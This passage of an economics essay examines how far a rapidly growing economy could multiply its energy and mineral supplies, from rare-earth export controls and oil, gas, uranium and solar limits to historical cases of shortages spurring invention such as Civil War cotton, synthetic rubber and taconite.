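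Rare-earth controls did more damage. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and the IEA reports that some carmakers had to slow or pause production. China announced broader controls in October, then suspended them a month later. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension runs until 10 January 2027. The ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States is on hold until 27 January, but sales to the American military remain forbidden, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

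Prices are good evidence that geology was not the cause. The IEA found that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. If the world had been running out of these metals, they would have become expensive in China too.

Congo's cobalt export controls had a similar effect. The country banned exports in February 2025 to raise low prices, then replaced the ban in October with quotas of up to 96,600 tonnes a year, less than half of what it mines. Cobalt prices rose by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026. The Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market report H1 2026* (2026) forecasts that world mine supply will fall from 267,000 tonnes in 2025 to 225,000 in 2026, mainly because of the quotas. Semafor's *DR Congo’s cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026) reports that the mining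 company Glencore cut its cobalt output by 39% in early 2026 while raising its copper output by 19%. So mining more copper does not guarantee more cobalt, even where the two metals occur together.

Other countries are building their own refineries, but slowly. Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, expects the United States to depend on Chinese rare earths well into the 2030s. Money only partly explains the slow pace. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, which is modest compared with what a disruption could cost.

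Much of the delay comes from equipment and skills. Outside China, only one company supplies the machines for grain boundary diffusion, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Only one or two suppliers make the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity. Some of China's controls also cover processing technology and machinery. A magnet factory in China could therefore copy a process that other factories there already use, while one in Europe or America might have to spend years redeveloping it.

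## How far existing power sources can be multiplied

Mines, smelters and magnet factories need energy, so an economy can keep copying them only if it also multiplies its power supply. The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts. A terawatt is a trillion watts, about the output of 1,000 large nuclear reactors.

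Fossil fuels supplied 86% of this energy. The total counts all the heat in the fuel (Carbon Brief, *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*), but engines and power stations lose much of that heat. If one unit of electricity can replace three units of fossil fuel, as Binder assumes, an all-electric economy of today's size would need a steady supply of about 8 terawatts of electricity, a little more than twice what the world now generates.

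| Source | Output in 2025, terawatts | Growth in 2025 | First limit on a much larger economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 6.4 | 1.3% | Fuel, at two to three times today's economy |
| Gas | 4.8 | 1.6% | Fuel, at eight to ten times today's economy |
| Coal | 5.3 | 0.7% | Climate |
| Nuclear fission | 0.3 | Small | Uranium, at about ten times today's nuclear output |
| Solar | 0.3 | 30% | Silver and storage, and much later land |

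The fossil fuel figures are for heat and come from totals that DB2 quotes in the forum post *The 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy is now out*. The nuclear and solar figures are for electricity.

### Oil runs short first

Construction burns oil, whereas copper stays in the finished building, so Binder estimates how much oil it took to build everything that now exists. He puts total extraction so far at about 1,570 billion barrels, of which roughly a third, 500 billion, went into today's stock of buildings and equipment. A second copy would take another 500 billion. Transport and other everyday uses during construction would bring the total to between 700 and 1,000 billion.

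| Size of economy | Oil needed, billion barrels | Gas needed, trillion cubic metres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 700 to 1,000 | 75 |
| 5 times | 2,500 to 3,500 | 300 |
| 10 times | More than 4,500 | 675 |
| Recoverable amount left | 1,500 | 790 |

Binder concludes that there is enough oil to build about twice today's capital stock. His own figures imply slightly more, an economy two and a half to three times today's size. Oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels, but each barrel would need three to five times as much equipment as a barrel of oil does today.

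His estimate of a third is rough. One commenter on his study noted that smelters and power stations, which play a large part in building capital, rely more on other fuels. But even if the true share were half as large, oil would run short before the economy reached five times its present size.

Producers would also struggle to pump the oil fast enough. The world uses 103 million barrels a day, or about 38 billion a year. If the first doubling took four to five years, as in Binder's model of the transition, oil producers would have to supply four to seven times that amount each year. In the period of unusually fast growth before 1973, oil use rose by 7.8% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about nine years.

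Most of the replacements are existing products. More than a quarter of new cars sold in 2025 were electric, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), and manufacturers already sell battery-powered trucks and excavators. Aircraft and long-distance ships are harder to electrify, but they could burn synthetic fuel. South Africa has made synthetic motor fuel from coal since the 1950s. Binder accepts that such substitutes exist and says his limit applies only to today's production methods.

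### Gas and the wait for turbines

People have used only about 16% of the gas they could recover, compared with half of the oil. Building an economy ten times as large would raise the share of gas used to 88%, and each unit of gas would take three to four times as much equipment to extract. Gas could therefore support about three doublings of the economy.

For now, turbines are scarcer than gas. GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, reported that its gas turbine backlog, including reservations, grew from 62 to 83 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. By July 2026 it had reached 116 gigawatts, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Customers of its German competitor Siemens Energy wait three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Some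 AI companies have stopped waiting for a grid connection and are building their own gas plants. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3-gigawatt plant in Texas in October 2025.

As in chipmaking, suppliers may be expanding slowly out of caution, so the queue is a poor measure of how fast anyone could copy a turbine factory. GE Vernova's turbine orders had already slowed by October (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Siemens Energy is more confident and expects that high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). The large manufacturers are all expanding, and the Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But 2031 would be too late for an economy that doubled every year or two, so it would have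 to build many more turbine factories before it built the power stations.

### Coal and the climate

Coal is far more plentiful. Binder estimates that people have mined about 400 billion tonnes and that more than 10,000 billion remain. If building today's capital stock took a third of the coal mined so far, enough is left to build dozens of copies of it. The remaining coal would come from deeper and thinner seams, and in an economy ten times the size of today's, mining each tonne would take about four times as much equipment as it does now.

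The climate would be a problem much sooner. Energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. An economy ten times as large that used the same fuels would emit a trillion tonnes in less than three years. At a hundred times today's size, it would emit enough each year to warm the planet by about 1.6°C.

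How much warming limits coal use depends on what governments and owners are willing to accept, since a hotter planet would not physically prevent robots from mining coal. Binder considers wind and hydropower too limited for a much larger economy, so nuclear and solar power would have to replace coal.

### Uranium for many more reactors

Nuclear reactors generated 8.8% of the world's electricity in 2025, about 2,800 terawatt-hours. Binder objects to relying on them mainly because they take years to build, and even the reactors South Korea built to repeated designs took more than four years.

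Uranium supply looks like an equally serious problem. The Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency put identified resources at about 8 million tonnes, and today's reactors use roughly 60,000 tonnes a year. At that rate the uranium would last about 130 years, or 13 years if nuclear output were ten times as high. Even that output would supply only two-fifths of the electricity that an all-electric economy of today's size would need. If reactors supplied all the electricity for an all-electric economy ten times as large, they would use up the identified uranium in about six months.

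Exploration would find more uranium, and reactor owners could afford much poorer ore because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. But supply would have to grow a hundredfold to run an economy ten times as large for 50 years.

Breeder reactors can get around 60 times as much energy from each tonne of uranium as ordinary reactors can. They do this by turning the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly leave unused, into plutonium fuel. Russia has run one since 1980 and a larger one since 2016, so there are working designs to copy, though very few. A breeder typically needs a decade or more to make enough spare plutonium to start another. Builders could start new breeders with enriched uranium instead, but that would use up the mined supply faster.

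Seawater contains more than 4 billion tonnes of uranium. Researchers have extracted small amounts in trials, but nobody has built a commercial plant. An economy could therefore double its nuclear output a few times by copying ordinary reactors, but it would then need new uranium deposits, many more breeder reactors or a new industry to extract uranium from seawater.

### Energy payback time limits growth

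A solar farm needs no fuel, but building it takes energy. Its energy payback time is how long it must run to produce that much energy. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is 10 days.

Payback time limits how fast a power source can multiply using only its own energy:

g ≤ 1/T

With a payback time of one year, solar power could grow at a continuous rate of at most 1.0 per year, which means doubling every 0.69 years. Growing that fast would require putting all its output into building more panels.

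In the fourth part of his series, Binder compares two versions of the US economy. Both use present technology, with wartime-style running hours and robots instead of workers. He leaves out construction delays and any equipment and buildings that exist only for human workers. With today's energy sources, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year. If the economy runs on electricity from today's solar panels, the rate falls to 0.48, and the doubling time rises from about seven months to 17.

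The rate falls because solar farms take far more energy to build for the electricity they supply. Most of the energy from a gas plant comes out of the ground as fuel, so the plant can be small and take little energy to build. In Binder's model, power generation now takes about a month to produce the electricity used to make its equipment. Solar panels take 19 months. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and the energy needs of other industries lower the limit further. With either energy source, machine-tool factories take about a month to make as many machine tools as went into their own equipment.

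When Binder sets the cost of energy to zero, the maximum growth rate rises from 1.15 to only about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

The payback limit also applies only when solar power has to supply the energy for its own expansion, and fossil fuels could supply that energy at first. If panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, building enough for an all-electric economy of today's size would take about two years' worth of the world's electricity. Generating all of that from coal would release around 70 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or two years of present emissions, and warm the planet by about 0.03°C. Fossil fuels could therefore power the switch to solar with modest warming, as long as most of the extra energy went into building panels.

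### Why solar additions are falling

Solar output grew by about 600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to around 2,800, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That was more than double the output in 2022. de l'Epine (2026) puts the total capacity installed by the end of the year at 2.9 terawatts, which is the panels' combined rating in full sun. Their output over the whole year, including nights, averaged only 0.32 terawatts.

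The IEA expects annual solar additions to fall from 634 gigawatts in 2025 to 547 in 2026, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. The research company BloombergNEF expects 556 in 2026. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports both forecasts and attributes the fall mainly to China, where a 2025 reform made solar companies sell power at market prices, which are much lower than the prices they received before. Estimates of the 2025 additions range from 605 gigawatts to the 664 in TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025*, partly because analysts measure capacity differently.

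The IEA expects the world to add 3.6 terawatts of solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That would slightly more than double the installed total in six years.

Panel factories can already produce more than 1,000 gigawatts a year, so none of this is evidence that they are hard to copy. Sales are well below that because customers in the largest markets already have more midday power than they can use. De l'Epine does not expect installations to reach 1,000 gigawatts a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop. In an industrial explosion, new factories could use much of the extra power, especially if builders put them next to the solar farms.

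Grids are harder to expand. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) lists connection delays among the obstacles to renewable projects in 2025, and Saur Energy reports that 40% of Europe's grids are more than 40 years old. Siemens Energy plans to expand its capacity to make transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, by 50% by 2030. An economy doubling every two years would need to quadruple that capacity over about the same period. Transformers and power lines are familiar products, though, and slow permits cause part of the delay in Europe.

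### Silver, copper and tin in today's panels

On sunny sites, a panel's average output is about a fifth of its rating. Supplying 8 terawatts would therefore take about 40 terawatts of panels, 14 times what the world has now. The table uses rough industry averages for the metal in current solar farms, including their cables but excluding batteries and long-distance lines.

| Metal | Tonnes per gigawatt | For today's economy, million tonnes | For a tenfold economy, million tonnes | Known reserves, million tonnes |
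|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Copper | 2,800 | 110 | 1,100 | 980 |
| Tin | 60 | 2.4 | 24 | 6 |

Silver would run short first. Manufacturers print thin silver lines on solar cells to collect the current, and powering just today's economy with them would take about two-thirds of known reserves. Extracting silver from much poorer sources would be extremely expensive. One commenter on Binder's study calculated that getting a year's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

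Copper can replace silver in solar cells. The American company SunPower began selling cells with copper-plated contacts in the 2000s, and the Chinese company Aiko sells panels with no silver. Builders could copy those factories. The contacts would add very little to a solar farm's copper use, most of which is in cables, where aluminium is a familiar substitute.

Tin, which is used in the solder that joins solar cells, is a harder problem. Reserves would run out when the economy was about two and a half times its present size. Solders with less tin exist, but they often melt at higher temperatures, which can damage thin cells. Companies would look for more tin, and manufacturers would probably also need to use thinner coatings and adapt their production lines. This engineering would use known materials but go beyond exact copying.

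### Power at night

Factories that run around the clock need electricity after sunset. Storing 12 hours of supply for an all-electric economy of today's size would take nearly 100 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, about 50 years of present production. Cloudy weeks and winters would require even more. Binder agreed with a commenter that the four hours of storage in one of his calculations was not nearly enough.

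Battery production can expand quickly. Ember reports that the world's battery storage capacity grew by 66% in 2025, fast enough to double in less than a year and a half. Lithium supply is a tighter limit. Batteries need about 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour, so storage would require about 10 million tonnes for today's economy and 100 million tonnes for one ten times larger. The larger amount would be most of the world's known lithium, and vehicles and robots need batteries too.

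Sodium batteries would avoid this limit, but making them would still take a lot of energy and equipment. Binder's description suggests that the 0.48 growth rate is for panels alone, in which case adding batteries would lower it. Factories could do without batteries by running only in daylight, but their machines would then be idle more than half the time.

### A panel that pays back in days

Binder also asks how fast solar power could multiply if engineers designed it for that purpose. Today's panels last about 25 years, and much of their material protects them from decades of weather. In an economy that doubles within months, a panel can be worth building even if it lasts only a year.

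His design is a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. Each layer is half a micrometre thick and captures a different part of the spectrum, an arrangement called a tandem cell.

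A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. On a sunny site it would produce an average of 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day, so the film would repay its energy in little more than a day. The rest of the system adds more:

| System | Energy payback time |
|---|---|
| Film, local cables and voltage converters | 1.7 days |
| The same with storage | 4.3 days |
| The same with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line | 10.4 days |

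The factories that make the film, cables and batteries also take energy to build. When Binder includes these factories and some construction delays, he finds that the system with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line could double in about 16 days. If factories needed as much equipment as they do today, doubling would take about 32 days before counting delays. Both are limits for energy alone, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips could take longer to copy.

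This system is well beyond anything that builders could copy now. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached an efficiency of 28%, and Binder assumes 25% for film produced on an enormous scale. The British company Oxford PV began selling panels with perovskite on top of silicon in 2024, but nobody makes film with two perovskite layers in large quantities. The batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust, depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours but that would have to last a year. The design, which Binder worked out with help from Claude, allows for decades of engineering advances.

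The doubling times of a few weeks are therefore estimates of what invention could achieve, and 0.48 a year is the better guide to growth by copying. Engineers might get part of the benefit sooner by making ordinary silicon panels lighter and less durable, but those panels would also be new designs.

### What the thin panels would need

Binder calculated the materials his system would need at several scales, in millions of tonnes. Eighteen terawatts is close to the world's present energy use, but because it would all be electricity, it could run an economy more than twice today's size. A hundred terawatts could run an economy about 12 times today's size, and a petawatt (1,000 terawatts) could run one about 125 times today's size.

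| Element | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1 petawatt | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 at most |

The system would need about a sixteenth as much copper as today's solar farms for the same output. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run out at between 60 and 70 terawatts. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Binder thinks a perovskite without caesium should be possible, which would be another new design. Nickel and tin reserves would last until roughly 500 terawatts.

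These amounts would build the system once, but the panels last only a year, so the economy would need the same amounts again every year unless it recycled the old ones. At 100 terawatts, even recycling 90% of the iodine would leave 900,000 tonnes to replace each year, about a seventh of known reserves.

### Land and waste heat

Sunlight would allow far more growth than these materials would. Binder uses an average of 200 watts per square metre for a sunny site. If all land received that much, a slight overestimate, the total would be about 30,000 terawatts. Today's solar output would have to double 16 to 17 times to match it.

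Panels that turned a fifth of this sunlight into electricity would produce 6,000 terawatts, about 14 doublings of today's solar output. Solar needs between four and five of those doublings before it alone can power today's economy, so the economy could double fewer than ten times. Reaching that limit would also mean covering every farm, forest and city with panels. Panels on a tenth of the land could power an economy about 75 times today's size, or just over six doublings. Present solar farms leave gaps between rows and often produce around a quarter as much electricity per square metre of land as this assumes, so builders would have to pack panels more tightly to get that far.

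Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, including the heat from using the electricity. Solar panels use sunlight that already reaches the ground, but they are darker than most deserts. Pale sand reflects about 35% of sunlight and a panel about 10%. A panel therefore absorbs 50 watts per square metre more than the sand would, while producing 40 watts of electricity.

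The warming figures in the table come from averaging this heat over the Earth's surface and assuming that each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by 0.8°C, a typical estimate for greenhouse warming.

| Size of all-electric economy | Warming with nuclear power | Warming with solar power in pale deserts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.04°C | 0.02°C |
| 10 times | 0.4°C | 0.2°C |
| 100 times | 3.8°C | 1.6°C |

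Waste heat is therefore a minor problem for the first three doublings and a serious one by the sixth or seventh. The warming would take decades to fully develop because the oceans heat up slowly, so an economy that doubled every year or two could exceed a safe level of waste heat long before most of the warming occurred. Solar panels on darker ground would cause less warming, but much of that ground is farmland or forest.

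## How quickly scarcity has produced new methods

Some scarce materials have ready substitutes, such as aluminium for copper in cables, but replacing others would require new solders, catalysts or machines. In an economy that doubled every year, engineers would have only about three years to develop these before output grew tenfold.

Past shortages give some idea of how long it takes to invent a method that works, and how long companies then take to build enough plants to use it widely. The two steps can take very different amounts of time, so it helps to measure them separately.

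### When a shortage attracts inventors

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks suggested that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. One objection is that companies want to cut total costs, and a dollar saved on cheap labour is worth as much as a dollar saved on expensive copper, so a high price alone doesn't explain why inventors would concentrate on the scarce input.

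Daron Acemoglu gave a fuller explanation around 2000 with his theory of directed technical change. Inventors in his model care about how much they can earn from a new machine. Scarcity raises the price of goods made with the scarce input, so a machine that helps make them is worth more. But there is also less of the input to use with the machine, so the inventor sells fewer.

The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily buyers can switch between two inputs. If the price of one rises by 1% relative to the other, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. The table shows what happens when the supply of one input halves while the other stays the same, before anyone invents anything new.

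| σ | Relative price of the scarce input | Relative spending on the scarce input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |

In Acemoglu's model, inventors work on what buyers spend money on. When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, buyers spend more on it, and inventors relieve the shortage by finding ways to get more out of it. If the input is easy to replace, buyers switch to a substitute and inventors improve that instead, which also relieves the shortage.

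Scarcity can also fail to attract inventors. The market may be too small to repay the cost of developing a new design, or companies may expect the shortage to end before they could sell one. High prices also don't make a problem easier to solve when nobody knows how to approach it.

### Four sudden shortages

When the American Civil War began in April 1861, cotton textiles were Britain's largest manufacturing industry, and the southern United States supplied 77% of its raw cotton. The northern navy's blockade cut that supply, and British output fell by as much as half. India was the only other large supplier, but its cotton was dirty and had small seeds that clung to the fibres. American gins, the machines that pull out the seeds, tended to cut these fibres.

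*Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) uses patents to measure how quickly inventors responded to the cotton shortage. Before the American Civil War, the three types of machine that mattered most for Indian cotton accounted for 4% to 6% of patents in the main categories of preparing and spinning machinery. Their share passed 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867. Inventors favoured the cotton that had become relatively abundant, as the theory predicts when mills can easily swap one input for another. They largely ignored Brazilian and Egyptian cotton because those crops were too small to justify new machines.

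None of this required new science, and engineers could often modify machines that mills already had. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow received 53 orders to modify at least 1,085 carding machines, which comb dirt out of the fibre. Gins took longer because British firms had little experience of making them. Even so, Dobson & Barlow, which had made none before the war, produced four successive gin designs in four years.

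The new machines solved only part of the problem. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 16% to 18% by 1866–68, compared with about 10% for other cotton. Engineers had therefore removed between a third and a half of the extra waste. British production did not fully recover until the war ended.

Synthetic rubber spread much faster because chemists had invented it before the shortage. In early 1942, Japan captured the plantations that had supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber. By then, German factories were already producing a rubber made from butadiene and styrene, which the German company IG Farben had patented in 1929. The US government paid for dozens of factories, and rival companies shared their research.

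American output of this rubber rose from 231 tons in 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945, which is nearly 12 doublings in four years. By the end, the plants were making about as much rubber as the whole country had used before the war, though heavy tyres still needed some natural rubber. The episode is better evidence about the speed of copying than about the speed of invention, because engineers were expanding a process that already worked.

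The cobalt crisis of 1978 produced both kinds of response. Rebels invaded the mining province of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), the largest cobalt supplier. The mines soon reopened, but buyers feared worse disruption, and producers roughly quadrupled their price within a year. Many magnets then contained cobalt, and within about two years loudspeaker makers had largely switched to ferrite magnets, which had been sold since the 1950s.

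Ferrite was too weak for some uses, so replacing cobalt in those uses required an invention. In 1983, General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo Special Metals each announced a neodymium magnet. Physicists already understood magnets that combined rare earths with cobalt, but they did not know of the compound that neodymium magnets depend on. Masato Sagawa, who led the Japanese work, has said that he had the idea in January 1978, a few months before the invasion, so the crisis better explains the interest in his magnet than how he thought of it. Companies began selling neodymium magnets in the mid-1980s and were using them widely in computer disk drives by about 1990.

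Manufacturers had escaped a cobalt shortage by becoming dependent on rare earths. In July 2010, China cut its rare-earth export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and prices rose 10- to 45-fold. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found a surge in patents outside China for ways to use less of these metals or none. Toyota and other manufacturers announced work on such methods within months.

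New mines took longer. A large processing plant in Malaysia started production in 2013, and the new suppliers ran below their planned capacity for years. Prices began to fall in late 2011, before China lifted its quotas in 2015, so buyers had probably started to adapt, though an end to panic buying would also have lowered prices. In a model of world trade, Alfaro and colleagues found that new technology offset almost all of other countries' losses. The model covers a restriction that governments can lift and represents inventions as a general improvement in efficiency, so this is weak evidence about a physical shortage that keeps getting worse.

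### Two ores that became poorer

Mining companies usually have decades of warning that their best ore is running out. Around 1900, electrification was raising the demand for copper while rich veins were becoming harder to find. In 1899, two American engineers, Daniel Jackling and Robert Gemmell, proposed mining an entire hillside of 2% ore at Bingham Canyon in Utah. Steam shovels began digging there in 1906. Builders already used such shovels for railway cuttings, and mining companies used them for iron ore, so the new idea was mainly to work at a much larger scale.

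Flotation was harder to invent. In 1877, two German brothers patented a way to float graphite on bubbles, but the process that transformed mining grew out of work at Broken Hill in Australia, where mills could not recover the zinc from their ore. The London company Minerals Separation patented froth flotation in 1905. Large American copper mills adopted it from about 1915, and it was the standard method by the end of the 1920s. Engineers got it working mostly by trial and error, years before chemists could explain it properly.

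Methods for using taconite, a hard rock with 25% to 30% iron, took even longer to develop. Most American steelmakers relied on Minnesota's richer ore, and the Second World War used up so much of it that they began to worry about the supply. Edward Davis of the University of Minnesota had been working on taconite since the 1910s. The basic method was to crush the rock and pull out the iron mineral with magnets. Thomas Edison had tried this on another ore in the 1890s, but he lost a fortune when cheap Minnesota ore reached the market.

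The first taconite plant opened in 1922 and closed two years later because it could not compete. Engineers still had to find better drills for the rock and a way to bake the powdered ore into pellets that a blast furnace could use. The first very large plants opened in the mid-1950s, about a decade after companies started to take the shortage seriously and four decades after Davis began.

The table compares the cases. The dates for large-scale use are approximate, because no single year marks the change.

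| New method | Shortage | Invention | Large-scale use | Was the science known before the shortage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for Indian cotton | 1861 | 1861–1864 | Mid-1860s | Yes |
| Synthetic rubber | 1942 | 1929 | 1944 | Yes |
| Ferrite magnets in place of cobalt | 1978 | Early 1950s | 1980 | Yes |
| Neodymium magnets | 1978 | 1982–1983 | 1990 | Partly |
| Open-pit copper mining | Gradual, from the 1890s | 1899 | 1907 | Yes |
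| Flotation of copper ore | Gradual, from the 1890s | 1905 | 1920s | No |
| Taconite pellets | Gradual, urgent by 1945 | 1910s to 1940s | Late 1950s | Mostly |

Companies replaced a scarce material within two or three years when they already had a working substitute or could modify a familiar machine. When they needed a new material or process, the replacement took a decade or more. The size of the emergency mattered too. America built its rubber industry in wartime with public money, while taconite had to wait until it could compete with richer ore.

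New methods face a further delay in mining. According to Daly, Humphreys and colleagues, in *Global Challenges for Innovation in the Mining Industries*, developing a mine can easily take three to four years after its owners have raised the money, and the mine then keeps its main technology for a very long time. Most of the gain from a better method therefore comes from new mines. Old mines would slow change less in a fast-growing economy, because most of its mines would be new.

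### What patents show about speed

Famous cases may not be typical, so economists have also measured how patenting responds to prices across many technologies. The table shows three sets of results, scaled to a doubling of the price.

| Study | Patents covered | Increase if the price doubles | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popp | American energy patents, 1970–1994 | 28% | More than half within five years |
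| Ley and colleagues | Green patents in 18 rich countries over 30 years | 28% | Grows with a longer lag |
| Bastianin and colleagues | Patents for saving 20 critical minerals, 1981–2020 | 12% | Mostly in the third year |

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), Popp found that inventors responded to the quality of existing knowledge as well as to prices. In his 1999 draft, patents in most of the energy fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. A likely reason is that inventors had used up the easiest ideas, so each further year of research produced less. Ley, Stucki and Woerter used average energy prices over the previous five years, so their result describes the effect of a lasting price increase.

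The response for minerals has strengthened over time. Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2026), in *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies*, found that since 2000 a doubling of prices has raised the share of patents that save minerals by about a quarter. For rare earths, the estimate over the full period is close to 90%. But they found only 765 such patents among about 145,000 that mention a critical mineral. By their main estimate, doubling mineral prices would raise the share of mineral-saving patents from about 2% to 2.5%. A second method, which uses energy costs in mining countries to isolate changes in supply, gives 5.2%, with a wide margin of error.

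These estimates come mostly from ordinary price changes. A metal that became 20 times as expensive and stayed that way might attract far more inventors than the estimates imply. But a patent is only a step towards a product, and the studies do not measure how long it took to build factories.

Evidence from whole economies also points to a real but gradual response. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found in American data that companies could hardly replace energy with labour or equipment in the short run. Energy-saving technology began improving quickly with the oil shocks of the 1970s, which made substitution much easier in the long run. Yet the energy used per unit of American output fell slowly, by 1.2% a year in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.5% a year between 1950 and 2015, a rate at which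 it takes 46 years to halve (Shanker and Stern, 2018).

Scarcity may also move inventors around without increasing their number. In an earlier paper, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, found that when energy-saving technology improved faster, technology that saved labour and capital tended to improve more slowly. An industrial explosion could run short of copper, tin, silver and dysprosium within a few years of each other, and the work on each would then compete for the same laboratories and engineers. (More researchers, human or artificial, would ease this problem.)

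Some of the response to high prices involves no invention. *Fueling the innovative process* describes a 1999 study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of the air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogues between 1958 and 1993. Higher energy prices had little effect on the overall pace of technical change, but they led manufacturers to offer more of the efficient models they already knew how to make. An economy that only copied known designs could respond in the same way.

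### From wood to coal

Britain's change from wood to coal is the best-documented case of an economy outgrowing its main source of energy. Firewood and charcoal provided about 80% of the fuel used in England and Wales in 1560, 25% by 1700 and almost none by 1850. The amount of wood burned stayed roughly constant until 1800, so nearly all the growth in fuel use came from coal. The price of charcoal rose steeply from the early seventeenth century, while the price of coal changed little.

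*Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution* (Pezzey, Stern and Lu, 2017) models this change with two industries. One uses a fixed supply of wood, and the other can buy as much coal as it wants at a fixed price. A growing population makes wood scarcer for each worker, so inventors find it worthwhile to develop coal-burning machines, and growth accelerates. If wood starts out plentiful and the population grows slowly, inventors keep improving wood-burning machines, and the economy can stay nearly stagnant forever.

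Economic historians disagree about how much Britain needed coal. According to Pezzey and colleagues, Gregory Clark and David Jacks argue that Britain could have imported wood from the Baltic at about twice the cost of coal, with only modest harm to productivity. Pezzey and colleagues reply that this argument leaves out the effect of scarcity on invention.

On either view, the change was slow. For centuries people had burned coal for heat, but ironmakers and engine builders had to learn to use it for other work. Pezzey and colleagues note that a major invention could need more than a century of small improvements before it affected the whole economy. Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, but steam did not overtake water power in British industry until around 1830.

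### Problems that resisted invention

Histories of technology mostly describe problems that someone solved. Grubler (1995), in *Industrialization as a Historical Phenomenon*, warns of this bias and gives the sail-powered railway as an example of a forgotten failure. All the new methods in the table of cases eventually worked, so the dates are weak evidence of how often inventors fail.

Engineers improved the cleaning of Indian cotton in three years but took far longer to mechanise picking. According to Progressive Economics Forum's *What Caused the American Civil War?* (2013), machines were harvesting grain by the mid-nineteenth century, but cotton took almost another century despite many attempts. Cotton bolls ripen at different times, and a machine has to pull out the fibre without crushing the plant. Low wages in the American South also made a picking machine less valuable, so technical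 difficulty was probably not the only cause of the delay.

Titanium is a clearer case of failure. It is strong and light, and its ore is plentiful because it is one of the ten most common elements in the Earth's crust, but it is hard to separate the metal from oxygen cheaply. In the late 1930s, the metallurgist William Kroll developed a process that uses chlorine and magnesium to make titanium in batches over several days. Kroll expected a cheaper electrical process to replace it within about 15 years, as had happened with aluminium. Researchers at Cambridge announced a promising electrical process in 2000, but nearly all titanium metal still comes from Kroll's. Aircraft makers would have gained a great deal from cheap titanium, so the long delay is good evidence that strong demand does not guarantee an invention.

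A substitute that works may still have to wait for approval. The Atlantic Council's *Innovation as resilience* (2026) lists qualification, the testing a buyer requires before accepting a new material, among the obstacles to replacing scarce minerals. These tests can be quick for a loudspeaker but may take years for a jet engine, because engineers need to know how the material behaves as it ages.

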